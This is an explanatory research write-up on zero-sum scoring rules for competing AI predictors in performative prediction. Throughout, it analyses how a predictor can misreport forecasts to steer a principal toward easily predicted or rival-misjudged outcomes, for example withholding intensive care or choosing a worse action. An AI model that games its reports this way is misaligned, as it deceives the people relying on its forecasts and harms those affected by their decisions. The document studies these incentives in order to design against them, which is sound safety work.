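# Competing AI predictors with unequal knowledge or skill: incentives for honesty and for steering outcomes

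## Why score two predictors against each other, and what does the method assume?

A performative prediction changes the probability of the outcome it predicts. For example, a navigation system tells everyone leaving a concert that the back road is quickest, enough drivers follow the advice, and the back road jams. Or a bank's model rates a customer as likely to default, and the bank therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo and colleagues brought the idea into machine learning in 2020. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) surveys the research since then, most of which is about finding models that perform well on the data their own deployment produces.

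A narrower problem arises when a person or system, called the principal, uses predictions to choose what to do. A predictor rewarded for accuracy can use its reports to steer the principal toward outcomes that are easy to predict, which raises its reward. This problem affects oracle AI, a proposal in AI safety to restrict very capable systems to making forecasts and keep them from pursuing goals of their own. As a remedy, Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, proposed having two or more predictors forecast the same thing and rewarding each for the amount by which it outscores the others. The proof that this works assumes that all the predictors know the same things.

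Hudson illustrates the problem with an intensive-care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. Patients of one type die 90% of the time without the extra care and 20% of the time with it. No single forecast for such a patient can be accurate, because a forecast of 90% brings the extra care and lowers the risk to 20%, while a forecast of 20% means no extra care and a 90% risk. Ordinary training, which corrects the forecast a little at a time toward what happened, would keep moving it back and forth across the threshold. A predictor that looked for the best-scoring forecast would settle on exactly 70%, the highest forecast that does not bring the extra care. That forecast misses the resulting 90% risk by 20 points, whereas any forecast above 70% misses by more than 50. But more patients die under it than under a forecast above 70%, because they don't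 get the extra care.

Hudson lists several ways in which a predictor could come to do this without anyone intending it. The predictor may search over possible reports for the one with the highest expected score. Market competition or another selection process may favour predictors whose reports happen to influence events. Finally, a model trained only on historical data may keep the behaviour it learned there when it is used in a setting where its forecasts have effects.

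### Rewarding honest forecasts

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. Write p for the probabilities that a predictor reports, q for the true ones, and S(p, q) for the predictor's expected score. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses the standard definition, in which a rule is proper if S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for every p and q, and strictly proper if the inequality is strict whenever p differs from q. Under a strictly proper rule, a predictor maximises its expected score only by reporting its true belief, provided the report cannot affect the outcome.

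Two such rules recur in this literature. The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to whatever happened. As an added illustration, take a forecaster who believes that rain has a 70% chance. Reporting 70% gives an expected log score of −0.611 (with natural logarithms), reporting 90% gives −0.765 and reporting 50% gives −0.693. The Brier score is a penalty, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome written as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. For a yes-or-no event the expected penalty works out as

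(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term (p − q)² measures the error in the report, and an honest report makes it zero. The term q(1 − q) measures how unpredictable the event itself is. It is largest at even odds and zero when the outcome is certain.

A forecaster who cannot influence the event cannot change q(1 − q), so its best strategy is to report honestly. Most work on scoring rules considers only this case. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces the condition to a 1956 paper by McCarthy, who stated it as an explicit assumption. If a forecast can change q, the forecaster can also improve its score by making the outcome more predictable.

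Oesterheld and colleagues show that scoring rules can reward a lone predictor for inaccurate forecasts when people react to them. Call a forecast a fixed point if it is still accurate after people have reacted to it. For every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations with exactly one fixed point in which an inaccurate report scores better. Under fairly mild assumptions about how the world responds to forecasts, the best-scoring report is almost never a fixed point, and in their simulations errors above 5–10% were common. Even a predictor that reported only fixed points could do harm by choosing among them. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts the chance of a bank run, readers react, and three forecasts would prove accurate: 10%, 60% and 90%. Under the log score, 60% scores −0.673, while 10% and 90% both score −0.325, even though depositors would be much better off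 with the 10% forecast.

### Asking about each action separately

A natural solution is to ask what will happen if the principal takes a given action. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest this for part of the loan problem. The predictor would forecast the risk of default at each interest rate, so the forecast would already account for the rate's effect on the risk. Such a conditional prediction cannot change the probability it describes, as long as the forecast affects the outcome only through the principal's action.

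The principal takes only one action, so forecasts about the others can't be scored. Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that a lone predictor can gain from this by misreporting. In their example, a principal who wants a good outcome chooses between two actions. The true chance of a good outcome is 0.5 under action 1 and 0.25 under action 2, and the predictor receives the log score for whichever action the principal takes. If it reports both numbers honestly, the principal takes action 1 and the predictor's expected score is log 0.5, or −0.693. If it instead reports 0.2 for action 1 and the honest 0.25 for action 2, the principal takes action 2. The predictor's expected score rises to −0.562, because its report on action 2 is accurate and the outcome is easier to predict than one with even odds. The misreport halves the principal's chance of a good outcome, and it can't be detected from the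 result because action 1 was never taken.

The same problem arises in the intensive-care unit. Honest conditional forecasts would be 90% mortality without extra care and 20% with it. An honest forecaster expects a Brier penalty of 0.16 for a patient with a 20% risk and only 0.09 for one with a 90% risk. Hudson observes that the forecaster therefore scores best by reporting 90% without extra care and something above 90% with it, which makes withholding care look like the better choice.

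Othman and Sandholm proved that no adjustment of the scoring rule can fix this, as long as the rule is symmetric and the principal always takes the action that looks best. A symmetric rule scores the probabilities without regard to what the outcomes are, so a correct forecast of death earns as much as an equally confident correct forecast of recovery. Without symmetry, the principal has to build its own values into the reward. Oesterheld and Conitzer did this in 2020, with a predictor that recommends an action and is paid in proportion to the principal's resulting utility. Hudson objects that specifying a utility function in general environments is often difficult, and that the payment can go wrong if the outcome changes what the principal wants or is able to report. In 2011, Chen and colleagues kept symmetry but had the principal give every action some chance of being chosen, so that every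 forecast has some chance of being tested. A hospital that adopted their scheme would have to commit to withholding care at random now and then, and follow through.

### The zero-sum score

Hudson keeps both symmetry and the best action by adding a rival. Each predictor reports a forecast for every action, the principal chooses, the outcome arrives, and the first predictor receives

s(p₁, q) − s(p₂, q),

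where s is an ordinary strictly proper score and p₁ and p₂ are the two predictors' reports on the action taken. The second predictor receives the same amount with the sign reversed, so the two scores always add up to zero. With more than two predictors, each receives its own score minus the average of the others'.

The formula for the Brier penalty shows what the subtraction does. Both predictors face the same event, so both carry the same q(1 − q), and it cancels. What remains for the first predictor is

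(p₂ − q)² − (p₁ − q)²,

the rival's squared error minus its own. Making the world more predictable no longer pays, since it would help the rival just as much. Making the world less predictable does not pay either.

Suppose both predictors know the true q for every action, and the rival reports it. The rival then gets the highest possible expected score on any action. Whatever the first predictor reports, and whichever action follows, its expected score minus the rival's cannot exceed zero. Honest reporting yields exactly zero, so the first predictor has nothing to gain by changing its report. The same reasoning applies to the rival. Honesty on both sides is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that neither predictor can do better by changing only its own report.

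Replacing the rival's report p₂ with the true q depends on the assumption of shared knowledge. Subtracting the rival's score removes the whole benefit of moving to an action that is easier to predict only because an honest rival would get the same benefit. In the Othman and Sandholm example, a predictor that got the principal to take action 2 would score −0.562, and so would its honest rival. The difference would be zero, as it would have been on action 1.

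An added calculation with the same probabilities shows what a predictor loses by trying. It assumes the log score, an honest rival, and a principal who judges each action by the more favourable of the two predictions.

| First predictor's reports (action 1, action 2) | Action taken | Its log score | Rival's log score | Zero-sum score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: 0.5, 0.25 | 1 | −0.693 | −0.693 | 0 |
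| Runs down action 1: 0.2, 0.25 | 1 | −0.916 | −0.693 | −0.223 |
| Talks up action 2: 0.5, 0.6 | 2 | −0.815 | −0.562 | −0.253 |

Giving a falsely low prediction for action 1 doesn't change the decision, because the principal still has the rival's prediction of 0.5. The predictor can change the decision by giving a falsely high prediction for action 2, but the principal then takes the action that the prediction misdescribes.

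Hudson's main theorem shows that if the principal uses a zero-sum score and the optimistic rule from the table, then in every equilibrium it takes the action it would have chosen had it known q. This rules out dishonest equilibria in which the principal takes a bad action. An honest equilibrium would be less valuable if those existed too. The 2024 version of Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* calls the optimistic rule "optimistic-max", and the published version calls it "ISA-max". With two predictors, averaging the reports also works if the principal's preferences meet a standard condition, as expected-utility preferences do.

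The proof starts from the fact that every predictor's expected score in equilibrium is zero. With two predictors, this holds because their scores add up to zero and each can secure at least zero by reporting q throughout, since no rival can beat an honest report by someone who knows the truth. If a predictor exaggerates a poor action until it looks better than the best one really is, the principal takes an exaggerated action. The other predictor could then report the truth about that action without altering the choice, because under the optimistic rule the exaggerated forecast still decides. It would earn a positive score, so this cannot be an equilibrium. If a predictor instead understates the best action, the other could report it truthfully, the principal would take it, and the honest predictor would again earn a positive score. In equilibrium, therefore, every predictor reports truthfully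 on the best action and the principal takes it.

The guarantee is weaker for actions that the principal does not choose. A predictor gains nothing by misreporting them, but in general it also loses nothing unless the misreport is gross. Suppose, with the same two actions, that the rival reports 0.01 for action 2, where the truth is 0.25. The first predictor can then report 0.51, just enough to get action 2 chosen over action 1. This forecast is poor, but the rival's is worse under the log score, so the first predictor comes out 0.455 ahead on average. The threat of being exploited in this way limits how far a predictor can safely misreport an action it expects not to be chosen. Hudson notes that the limit depends on the scoring rule. In this added example, the Brier score would be more lenient than the log score, because the first predictor would lose 0.01 on average by making the same move.

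Hudson also proves a converse result that, among symmetric rules, only zero-sum scores of this form (give or take a term that depends solely on the rivals' reports) can give predictors an incentive to be honest whatever the principal's preferences. Developers who want this property therefore have to build it in deliberately, because looser competition will not supply it. For example, *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) introduced the setting of that name, in which several models share an environment that reacts to all of them. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) repeats the definition, in which each player minimises its own loss, not the difference between its loss and a rival's.

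### What the result takes for granted

The method assumes that each predictor treats the other's report as given, so the two must not collude. The principal must follow its announced decision rule even when the reports conflict, and Hudson concedes that committing to discard half of the information may be hard. The list of actions must also be detailed enough. If a diner asks only which restaurant to visit, for example, a forecast can still influence which dish they order. The principal can fix this by asking in stages, first about broad groups of actions and then about smaller groups within the preferred one. Hudson proves that this preserves the incentives and that the number of comparisons grows only with the logarithm of the number of actions, so a thousand actions would need about ten rounds of halving.

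The assumption that every predictor knows q is harder to design around. Hudson leaves relaxing it to future work, but suggests it is less of a concern when both predictors are part of the same model. Two systems built separately will rarely know exactly the same things, and they can differ in two ways.

Under information asymmetry, one predictor has evidence that the other lacks. For example, two systems might forecast mortality in an intensive-care unit, but only one receives the overnight blood results. The other system may reason perfectly well. Its forecasts can be right on average across patients who look alike to it, yet wrong for nearly every one of them. Giving it the blood results would remove its disadvantage.

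Under capability asymmetry, both predictors have the same evidence, but one draws more accurate conclusions from it. For example, both might read the same patient's chart, but only one works out that two of the listed drugs are dangerous together. The weaker predictor's forecasts may then be wrong in the same direction for every patient taking both drugs, and showing it the chart again would not help.

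The zero-sum score is calculated the same way whether the predictors are equal or unequal. If the stronger predictor knows the true probability q and reports it honestly, its expected score under the Brier rule is (p₂ − q)², the squared error of the rival's prediction p₂ for the action taken. Between equals, this score gap is zero for every action, so neither predictor cares what the principal does. A weaker rival will usually have larger errors for some actions than for others, which again gives the stronger predictor a stake in the decision.

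## What does a stronger predictor gain by steering toward its rival's mistakes?

The answer depends on how wrong the rival is about each action. To work it out, hold the weaker predictor's reports fixed, and suppose that the stronger predictor knows them as well as the true probability of every outcome. On any given action, the stronger predictor can't change its rival's score, and it maximises its own by reporting the truth. The most it can expect to earn there is

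s(q, q) − s(p₂, q),

where q is the true probability and p₂ is the weaker predictor's report. This is the score gap. Under a strictly proper rule it is zero if the rival is right and positive otherwise. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, call the same quantity the divergence of the scoring rule. It measures how far a forecast falls short of the best possible one. When two predictors compete over a choice between actions, it also ranks the actions by how much the stronger predictor would gain from each.

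This ranking can differ sharply from a lone predictor's. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2004) shows that every strictly proper rule corresponds to a curve that bends upward, whose height at q is an honest forecaster's expected score when the true probability is q. If a forecaster reports p₂ instead, its expected score is the height at q of the line tangent to the curve at p₂. The score gap is the vertical distance at q between the curve and that line. A lone predictor does best where the curve is highest, which is where outcomes are most predictable, while the stronger of two predictors does best where the curve is furthest above its rival's line, which can be at any height.

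For a yes-or-no event, the gap under the log score is

q log(q/p₂) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p₂)),

the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Under the Brier score it is (p₂ − q)². *Proper Calibeating* (2026) gives the Brier version for any number of outcomes, the squared distance between the two lists of probabilities. With two outcomes this counts the same error twice, which doubles every gap but leaves their order unchanged.

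The log-score gap can also be understood through betting, as *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) explains. Suppose a bookmaker's odds reflect p₂, and a bettor who knows q always stakes the share of their money that makes it grow fastest. The gap is then the expected logarithm of the factor by which one bet multiplies the bettor's money. MacKay repeats the advice to back the horse you think is undervalued, not the favourite. The stronger predictor is like a bettor who follows this advice and can also influence which race takes place.

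### How the incentive changes with the rival

Against an equally informed rival, the case that Hudson's theorem covers, every gap is zero.

At the other extreme, the rival has no information and reports even odds for everything. On a yes-or-no question, its log score is always −0.693 and its Brier penalty is always 0.25. The better predictor's zero-sum score is therefore its ordinary score plus a constant. The constant doesn't change which action scores best, so the predictor has the same incentive to favor predictable outcomes as it would with no rival. In the intensive-care example, the honest forecaster's Brier penalty is 0.09 without extra care and 0.16 with it, so it beats the rival by 0.16 and 0.09 respectively. Withholding care still improves its score by 0.07, as it did with no rival.

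A rival that knows a little more can make matters worse. MacKay compares forecasters with a lazy one who reports how often an event has happened in the past. In a constructed example, one patient in ten has died historically, so the rival reports a 10% risk for everyone. Treatment A does carry a 10% risk, but treatment B carries a 60% risk. The Brier gap is 0 for A and 0.25 for B, so the stronger predictor gains if the patient gets the more dangerous treatment. A lone predictor would prefer A, where its expected penalty is 0.09 instead of 0.24. Because the rival is right about ordinary cases, the stronger predictor can gain only from unusual ones, and unusual outcomes in a hospital are often bad.

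The rival may also predict nearly everything well but have one blind spot. In an example from early work on zero-sum scoring, two systems predict how a user will rate each film the user might watch. They make similar forecasts for most films, but one always predicts with certainty that the user will give *Pulp Fiction* a zero. The other system then benefits whenever the user watches *Pulp Fiction*, and the system with the blind spot no longer acts as a check on it.

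The film the stronger system steers toward doesn't have to be easy to predict, as an example with added numbers shows. Suppose ratings run from zero to five stars, and the user is equally likely to give *Pulp Fiction* any rating from one to five. The weaker system puts 99% on zero and 0.2% on each of the other ratings. The stronger system reports the true probabilities and expects a log score of −1.609, while its rival expects −6.215, so the gap is 4.605. If both systems know that another film will get four stars, both earn a perfect score of zero on it, and there is no gap. A lone predictor would steer the user toward the four-star film, but the stronger of the two systems would steer toward *Pulp Fiction*.

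If the weaker system had put no probability on ratings above zero, the log-score gap would have been infinite. Hudson points out that ruling out a possible outcome gives an expected log score of negative infinity but only a finitely bad Brier score. A developer could limit the gap by restricting the probabilities that predictors may report. If both must stay between 1% and 99%, the log-score gap on a yes-or-no question can't exceed about 4.6. The Brier-score gap can't exceed 1 even without this restriction.

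### An example with two actions

In the following constructed example, the weaker predictor is nearly right about the better action and badly wrong about the worse one.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True chance of a good outcome | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Weaker predictor's report | 0.75 | 0.1 |
| Stronger predictor's log score, if honest | −0.500 | −0.693 |
| Weaker predictor's log score | −0.507 | −1.204 |
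| Log-score gap | 0.007 | 0.511 |
| Brier-score gap | 0.0025 | 0.16 |

A principal who wants a good outcome should take action 1, and will do so if both predictors report their beliefs. A lone predictor would have no reason to steer the principal away from action 1, because it is also easier to predict. With a weaker rival present, the stronger predictor expects 0.504 more from action 2 than from action 1, so competition creates a conflict with the principal. In betting terms, a typical bet on action 2 would multiply the bettor's money by 1.67, compared with 1.007 for action 1.

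The stronger predictor can earn at most 0.504 by steering. That figure is calculated as if it reports honestly on the action taken, but it may have to report falsely to get action 2 chosen, which would reduce what it earns by an amount that depends on how the principal decides.

The same incentive arises in decision markets, where traders bet on what would happen under each possible decision and the principal follows the prices. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* (Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel, 2017) describes a manager choosing between two software developers, A and B. The market gives a 60% chance of finishing the project on time with A and 80% with B. An expert believes the right figures are 70% and 80%. B is the better hire under both estimates, but the expert can't make money on B because its price is already correct. The expert can profit by raising A's price to 70 cents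 and pushing B's below that, so that the manager hires A. The trades on B are then void, so the expert loses nothing on them. The existing market price corresponds to the weaker predictor, and the score gap between it and the expert is zero for B and, under the Brier score, 0.01 for A.

### Which mistakes attract the stronger predictor?

Which mistakes the stronger predictor prefers depends partly on the scoring rule. As MacKay explains, the Brier score penalises a small error equally wherever it falls, while the log score penalises it much more when the true probability is close to zero or one. Suppose the true chance of a side effect is 6% under one drug and 50% under another, and the weaker predictor reports 1% and 40%. The Brier gap is 0.0025 for the first drug and 0.01 for the second, so the stronger predictor prefers the second. The log-score gaps are 0.059 and 0.020, so under that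 rule it prefers the first. Waghmare and Ziegel note more generally that proper scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data.

The log-score case matters for AI because, as Oesterheld and colleagues observe, large language models are usually trained to minimize the negative log score. A stronger model with a zero-sum version of that objective would gain most from rare events to which its rival had given almost no probability.

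So far the stronger predictor has known exactly what its rival would report. In practice it might have to guess, but it would only need to know which kinds of question the rival handles badly, not the direction of the rival's error. If the rival's report varies unpredictably, the expected Brier gap is the square of its average error plus the variance of its reports. For example, a rival that is equally likely to say 40% or 60% about an event with even odds is right on average, but the expected gap is still 0.01. The rival's weak areas are harder to identify when the two systems are about equally capable, and there is less to gain, so steering may not make up for the harm that false reports do to the predictor's own score. This is somewhat reassuring about closely matched systems, though a very powerful predictor might find even small differences worth exploiting.

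### Would the weaker predictor push back?

The two predictors' scores add up to zero, so the weaker predictor loses whatever the stronger one gains from action 2. In the two-action example, the weaker predictor's true expected score is −0.007 under action 1 and −0.511 under action 2. It therefore seems to have as strong a reason to steer the principal away from action 2 as the stronger predictor has to steer the principal toward it, and one might hope that their efforts would cancel out.

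But the weaker predictor doesn't know the true probabilities, and it believes that action 2 has a 10% chance of a good outcome. If it foresees that its rival will report 50%, it expects to win by 0.368 on action 2 and by only 0.007 on action 1, where the two forecasts are close. So it also prefers action 2. Both predictors would like the principal to take the worse action, because each expects to gain from the other's error. Under the Brier score, if both report their beliefs, each expects to win by the same amount, (p₁ − p₂)², the square of their disagreement, so both prefer the action they disagree about most.

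A predictor that knows it is weaker may act differently, since it has reason to doubt its own forecasts when its rival disagrees. But if it knew exactly how its forecast for action 2 was wrong, it would correct the forecast and the gap would disappear. So any push-back has to come from a predictor that knows where its forecasts are unreliable but can't correct them. In the hospital, a system that knows it hasn't received the overnight blood results could be in that position. A system that has overlooked a dangerous combination of drugs usually wouldn't be, because it doesn't know it has missed anything.

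The weaker predictor also needs a way to influence the decision. Under the optimistic rule, for instance, it can't discourage the principal from choosing action 2 by lowering its forecast, because the principal uses the higher forecast. The stronger predictor may also be better at anticipating how the principal will react to a report. So two predictors with exactly opposite interests can have very unequal influence.

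In online experiments by Teschner and colleagues, manipulation disappeared once a second trader joined the market, which is some evidence that a second participant discourages it. However, the experimenters told participants the true odds, so the result concerns rivals with equal knowledge. When predictors are unequal, the weaker one is most likely to counter manipulation successfully if it knows which of its own forecasts to distrust and can move the decision as easily as its rival.

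### Does an unpredictable world hurt both equally?

When two predictors have equal knowledge and skill, added uncertainty lowers both scores by the same amount. One might hope that this at least stops a stronger predictor from steering toward less predictable outcomes.

A stronger predictor gains nothing from randomness that its rival also recognises. Suppose that under some action a fair coin decides the outcome, and both predictors know this. Both report 50%, so the gap between them is zero, however much better one of them is at predicting everything else.

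The argument fails when the rival doesn't notice the added uncertainty. Suppose a company can keep its current supplier or switch to a new one. The weaker predictor reports a 90% chance of on-time delivery for both. The stronger predictor reports the true chances, which are 90% for the current supplier and 50% for the new one. If the company switches, the stronger predictor's expected Brier penalty rises from 0.09 to 0.25, while its rival's rises from 0.09 to 0.41. The stronger predictor's expected penalty is then 0.16 lower than its rival's, whereas the two would have been equal had the company kept its current supplier.

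The term q(1 − q) still cancels here, so the 0.16 comes entirely from the rival's mistaken belief that the new supplier is as reliable as the old one. The stronger predictor therefore gains from situations that are too complicated for its rival but that it can still follow, and it has no reason to seek or avoid unpredictability in itself.

### A large incentive need not mean large harm

The score gap measures what the stronger predictor gains, but not what the principal loses. A symmetric scoring rule does not depend on what the outcomes are, so the gap is the same whether a "good outcome" means an enjoyable lunch or a patient's survival. Even when the stakes are fixed, the incentive and the harm can vary independently, as four constructed cases with the log score show. The first is the two-action example above.

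| True chance of a good outcome (action 1, action 2) | Weaker predictor's reports | Stronger predictor's extra gain from action 2 | Change in the chance of a good outcome if the principal takes action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.5 | 0.75, 0.1 | 0.504 | −0.3 |
| 0.8, 0.8 | 0.75, 0.1 | 1.356 | 0 |
| 0.8, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.15 | 0.011 | −0.7 |
| 0.5, 0.8 | 0.5, 0.1 | 1.363 | +0.3 |

When both actions have an 80% chance of success, the stronger predictor has a large incentive to steer, but the principal loses nothing if it succeeds. When the true chances are 0.5 and 0.8, steering would even help the principal, because the rival has badly underrated the better action. Hudson suggests that a similar effect may explain why, in an experiment, a model that had already learned to manipulate decisions unlearned this faster when it competed against a slightly different version of itself than against an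 identical copy. Whichever version predicted an action more accurately would have had an incentive to get it chosen, which may have helped training move away from manipulation.

The case with true chances of 0.8 and 0.1 is the most worrying. The weaker predictor is off by only five percentage points on one action, and the stronger predictor can gain only 0.011 by steering, but if the principal takes action 2, the chance of a good outcome falls by 70 percentage points. A predictor that maximises its expected score will pursue a gain of 0.011 as readily as one of 1.363, as long as the reports needed to steer the principal lose it less score than the steering gains. A small gap between the predictors therefore makes steering easier to deter, but doesn't limit the damage if steering succeeds.

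Good average accuracy also does not guarantee that all the gaps are small. Suppose the weaker predictor's errors follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of five percentage points. Its average Brier gap is then 0.0025. But if the predictors report on 1,000 actions and the errors are independent, the largest error will typically be about 17 points, which gives a gap of about 0.03, more than ten times the average. Zero-sum scoring needs a detailed list of actions, which therefore gives the stronger predictor more of its rival's mistakes to choose from.

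## Is honesty still an equilibrium when one predictor has private information?

Honesty is usually not an equilibrium when one predictor has private information. A predictor that knows its rival has better evidence can work out what the principal's choice will reveal about that evidence, and it scores better by building this into its forecasts than by reporting what it believes. Whether the principal also takes a worse action depends on how the principal combines the two sets of reports.

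### Modelling private information

In the standard model, both predictors start from a common prior, meaning the same correct probabilities for every state of the world. Each then sees a signal, a piece of evidence that the other may lack, updates its beliefs and reports a forecast for every action. Both know which of them is better informed. The choice and the scoring work as before, but an equilibrium is now a pair of plans for what to report after each possible signal. Each predictor's expected score averages over what the other may have seen.

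The usual definition of "better informed" comes from a 1953 paper by David Blackwell. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) uses a simple form of it, in which the better-informed side sees everything the other sees and something more. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2020) gives the general form, in which one source of evidence is at least as informative as a second if the second is a garbling of the first, meaning that someone could reproduce it by adding random noise to the first. Blackwell proved, for finitely many states and signals, that the second source is a garbling of the first exactly when the first is at least as useful in every decision a single person could face.

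A system with a patient's chart and the overnight blood results is better informed in this sense than a system with the chart alone. If one system has the blood results and the other has an X-ray, the definition doesn't rank them.

Under a common prior, the weaker predictor's honest forecast is the average of the forecasts that the stronger one might make. If the stronger predictor is equally likely to believe 90% or 10%, the weaker one's honest forecast is 50%. The common prior also means that the weaker predictor knows what the stronger one might learn and how likely each possibility is, unlike a system that has overlooked a dangerous combination of drugs. Conclusions from this model may not hold for a predictor that reasons badly from the same evidence.

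### Why extra evidence can't hurt the stronger predictor

The value of a zero-sum game is the expected score that one side gets when both play optimally. It is zero between equally informed predictors. Extra evidence can't lower the value for the side that receives it, because that side can ignore the evidence and report as it would have without it. Doing so guarantees at least the old value, even if the rival knows about the evidence and adapts.

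This reasoning depends on the game being zero-sum. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel repeat an example by Bassan and colleagues in which information hurts both players. One player guesses whether a card is red or black, and a second player hears the guess before making their own. If they name the same colour, each gets $2. Otherwise, whoever is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing. When neither knows the card, the second player names the opposite colour and each gets $3 on average. When both know it, both name the true colour and each gets only $2. Neither would gain by ignoring the card, because the other would collect the $6 whenever that player guessed wrong.

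Pęski worked out exactly when one arrangement of information is at least as good for a player as another in every finite zero-sum game. If the two players' signals are independent given the state of the world, then in Blackwell's sense the first arrangement must give the player evidence at least as informative as the second does, and give the rival evidence no more informative. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel extended this to games with infinitely many possible signals and moves, which are closer to forecasting because a forecaster can report any probability.

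Two of their conditions fit zero-sum scoring poorly. They assume bounded payoffs, but the log score is unbounded unless the developer limits the allowed reports. Their proof that an equilibrium exists also requires continuous payoffs, but the principal's choice switches abruptly when the forecast for one action overtakes the forecast for another. The argument about ignoring evidence still holds, because it concerns what the stronger predictor can guarantee for itself and doesn't need an equilibrium to exist.

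The better-informed predictor's extra information therefore never hurts its score. But the argument doesn't show that either predictor has a reason to be honest, or that the principal is protected.

### What the principal's choice reveals

Hudson spent much of the project looking for a scoring rule and a decision rule that would keep predictors honest despite private information. The main obstacle was that a forecast for an action is scored only if the principal takes that action. A predictor therefore has an incentive to report what it would believe after learning that the principal had taken the action. This can differ from what it believes beforehand, because the principal's choice depends partly on the rival's reports and so reveals something about the rival's evidence.

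As long as a small change in its report would not alter the choice, the weaker predictor's best forecast for an action a is

E[q_a | its own evidence, and the principal takes a].

This is the average true probability over the cases in which the forecast counts. Suppose a hospital operates only when the system with the blood results predicts that surgery will go well. The system without the results should then raise its forecast for surgery, because the hospital will operate only if the results were good. The obstacle doesn't arise in Hudson's theorem, because both predictors know q and so learn nothing from the choice. A predictor that already has all of its rival's evidence also learns nothing from the choice.

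Bidders in an auction have to make a similar correction. UNSW's *Dissecting the Nobel* (2020) reports that the petroleum engineers Capen, Clapp and Campbell noticed in the early 1970s that companies winning US oil leases earned unexpectedly low returns. The highest bid came from the company with the most optimistic estimate of the oil, while the truth was probably closer to the average estimate. Economists call this the winner's curse. Robert Wilson showed why rational bidders respond by bidding below their own best estimate (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2020).

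For a predictor, the correction can be upward or downward. If the principal takes an action because of the rival's favourable forecast, that is good news about the action, and the predictor should have made its own forecast higher. If the principal takes the action because of the predictor's own forecast, and the better-informed rival's forecast was less favourable, that is bad news about the action, just as winning an auction is bad news about the value of the item.

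Traders in decision markets face the same problem. The economist Robin Hanson proposed governing by such markets and called the idea futarchy. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, Dynomight objects with an example about two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B either always lands heads, which has a 59% chance of being true, or always lands tails. The coin with the more expensive contract gets flipped, and its contract pays $1 if it lands heads. Buyers of the other contract get their money back. A trader who expects others to find out which way coin B lands will pay more for B than for A, because the trader will make money if B always lands heads and will get a refund if it always lands tails, since its price will then collapse.

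So8res, a commenter on the essay, replied that this reasoning fails for a trader whose own bid would make B the more expensive coin. The market's choice of B would then no longer show that anyone else had found something out. Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, agrees that the price of B is biased, and attributes the bias to traders setting the price before information that influences the decision arrives. He would let people with access to that information trade, and would announce the timing of decisions just before making them. Two predictors that report simultaneously can't use this fix, because the weaker one must commit to a forecast before seeing what the stronger one knows.

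### The optimistic rule: the forecasts are wrong but the choice is right

A constructed example, similar to the coin example, shows the size of the effect. A safe action succeeds with probability 0.6, and both predictors know this. A risky action succeeds with probability 0.9 in a good state of the world and 0.1 in a bad one. The two states are equally likely and only the stronger predictor knows which one holds, so the weaker predictor gives the risky action a 0.5 probability of success. A principal who wants success could achieve it 75% of the time with the stronger predictor's evidence, by taking the risky action in the good state and the safe action in the bad one, but only 60% of the time with the weaker predictor's evidence alone. Babichenko counts one side as strictly better informed only if its extra evidence improves the best available decision in this way.

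Suppose the principal uses the optimistic rule and the log score. If both predictors report honestly, the principal chooses correctly in both states. In the good state, the stronger predictor's 0.9 for the risky action is higher than the 0.6 for the safe one. In the bad state, the highest forecast for the risky action is the weaker predictor's 0.5, so the principal takes the safe action.

But the weaker predictor's forecast for the risky action then counts only in the good state, where the true chance is 0.9. If it honestly reports 0.5, it loses 0.368 relative to its rival. Reporting 0.59 would reduce this loss to 0.239 without changing the principal's choice in either state, so honest reporting is not an equilibrium.

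However, the weaker predictor can't report 0.9 for the risky action. If its forecast for the safe action is honest, any forecast above 0.6 for the risky one makes the principal take the risky action in the bad state too. This is the limit So8res described, because choosing the risky action is evidence of the good state only while another predictor's forecast causes that choice. The table compares four sets of reports the weaker predictor could make when the stronger one is honest.

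| Weaker predictor's reports (safe, risky) | Good state: action taken, weaker predictor's loss | Bad state: action taken, weaker predictor's loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.5 (honest) | Risky, 0.368 | Safe, 0 | 0.184 |
| 0.6, 0.59 | Risky, 0.239 | Safe, 0 | 0.119 |
| 0.6, 0.61 | Risky, 0.214 | Risky, 0.572 | 0.393 |
| 0.75, 0.75 | Risky, 0.072 | Safe, 0.054 | 0.063 |

The last row is the weaker predictor's best reply, assuming the principal settles ties in favour of the safe action. Overstating the safe action too lets it raise its forecast for the risky action without ranking that action above the safe one. Its risky forecast counts when the truth is 0.9, and its safe forecast when the truth is 0.6. When the two forecasts are equal, the midpoint of 0.75 gives the smallest average loss.

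The stronger predictor has no reason to lie. In the good state, it earns 0.072 by reporting honestly and could earn at most 0.054 if the principal took the safe action. In the bad state, it earns 0.054 by reporting honestly. To get the principal to take the risky action instead, it would have to forecast more than 0.75 for an action with a 10% chance of success, and it would then score slightly worse than its rival. It is therefore an equilibrium for the stronger predictor to report honestly and the weaker one to misreport both actions, and the principal still makes the right choice in both states. The stronger predictor's informational advantage earns it 0.063 on average.

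Only honesty fails here, but that could still matter to a principal who wants the forecasts for planning as well as for choosing an action. In the bad state, the optimistic rule gives the safe action a 75% chance of success when the true chance is 60%.

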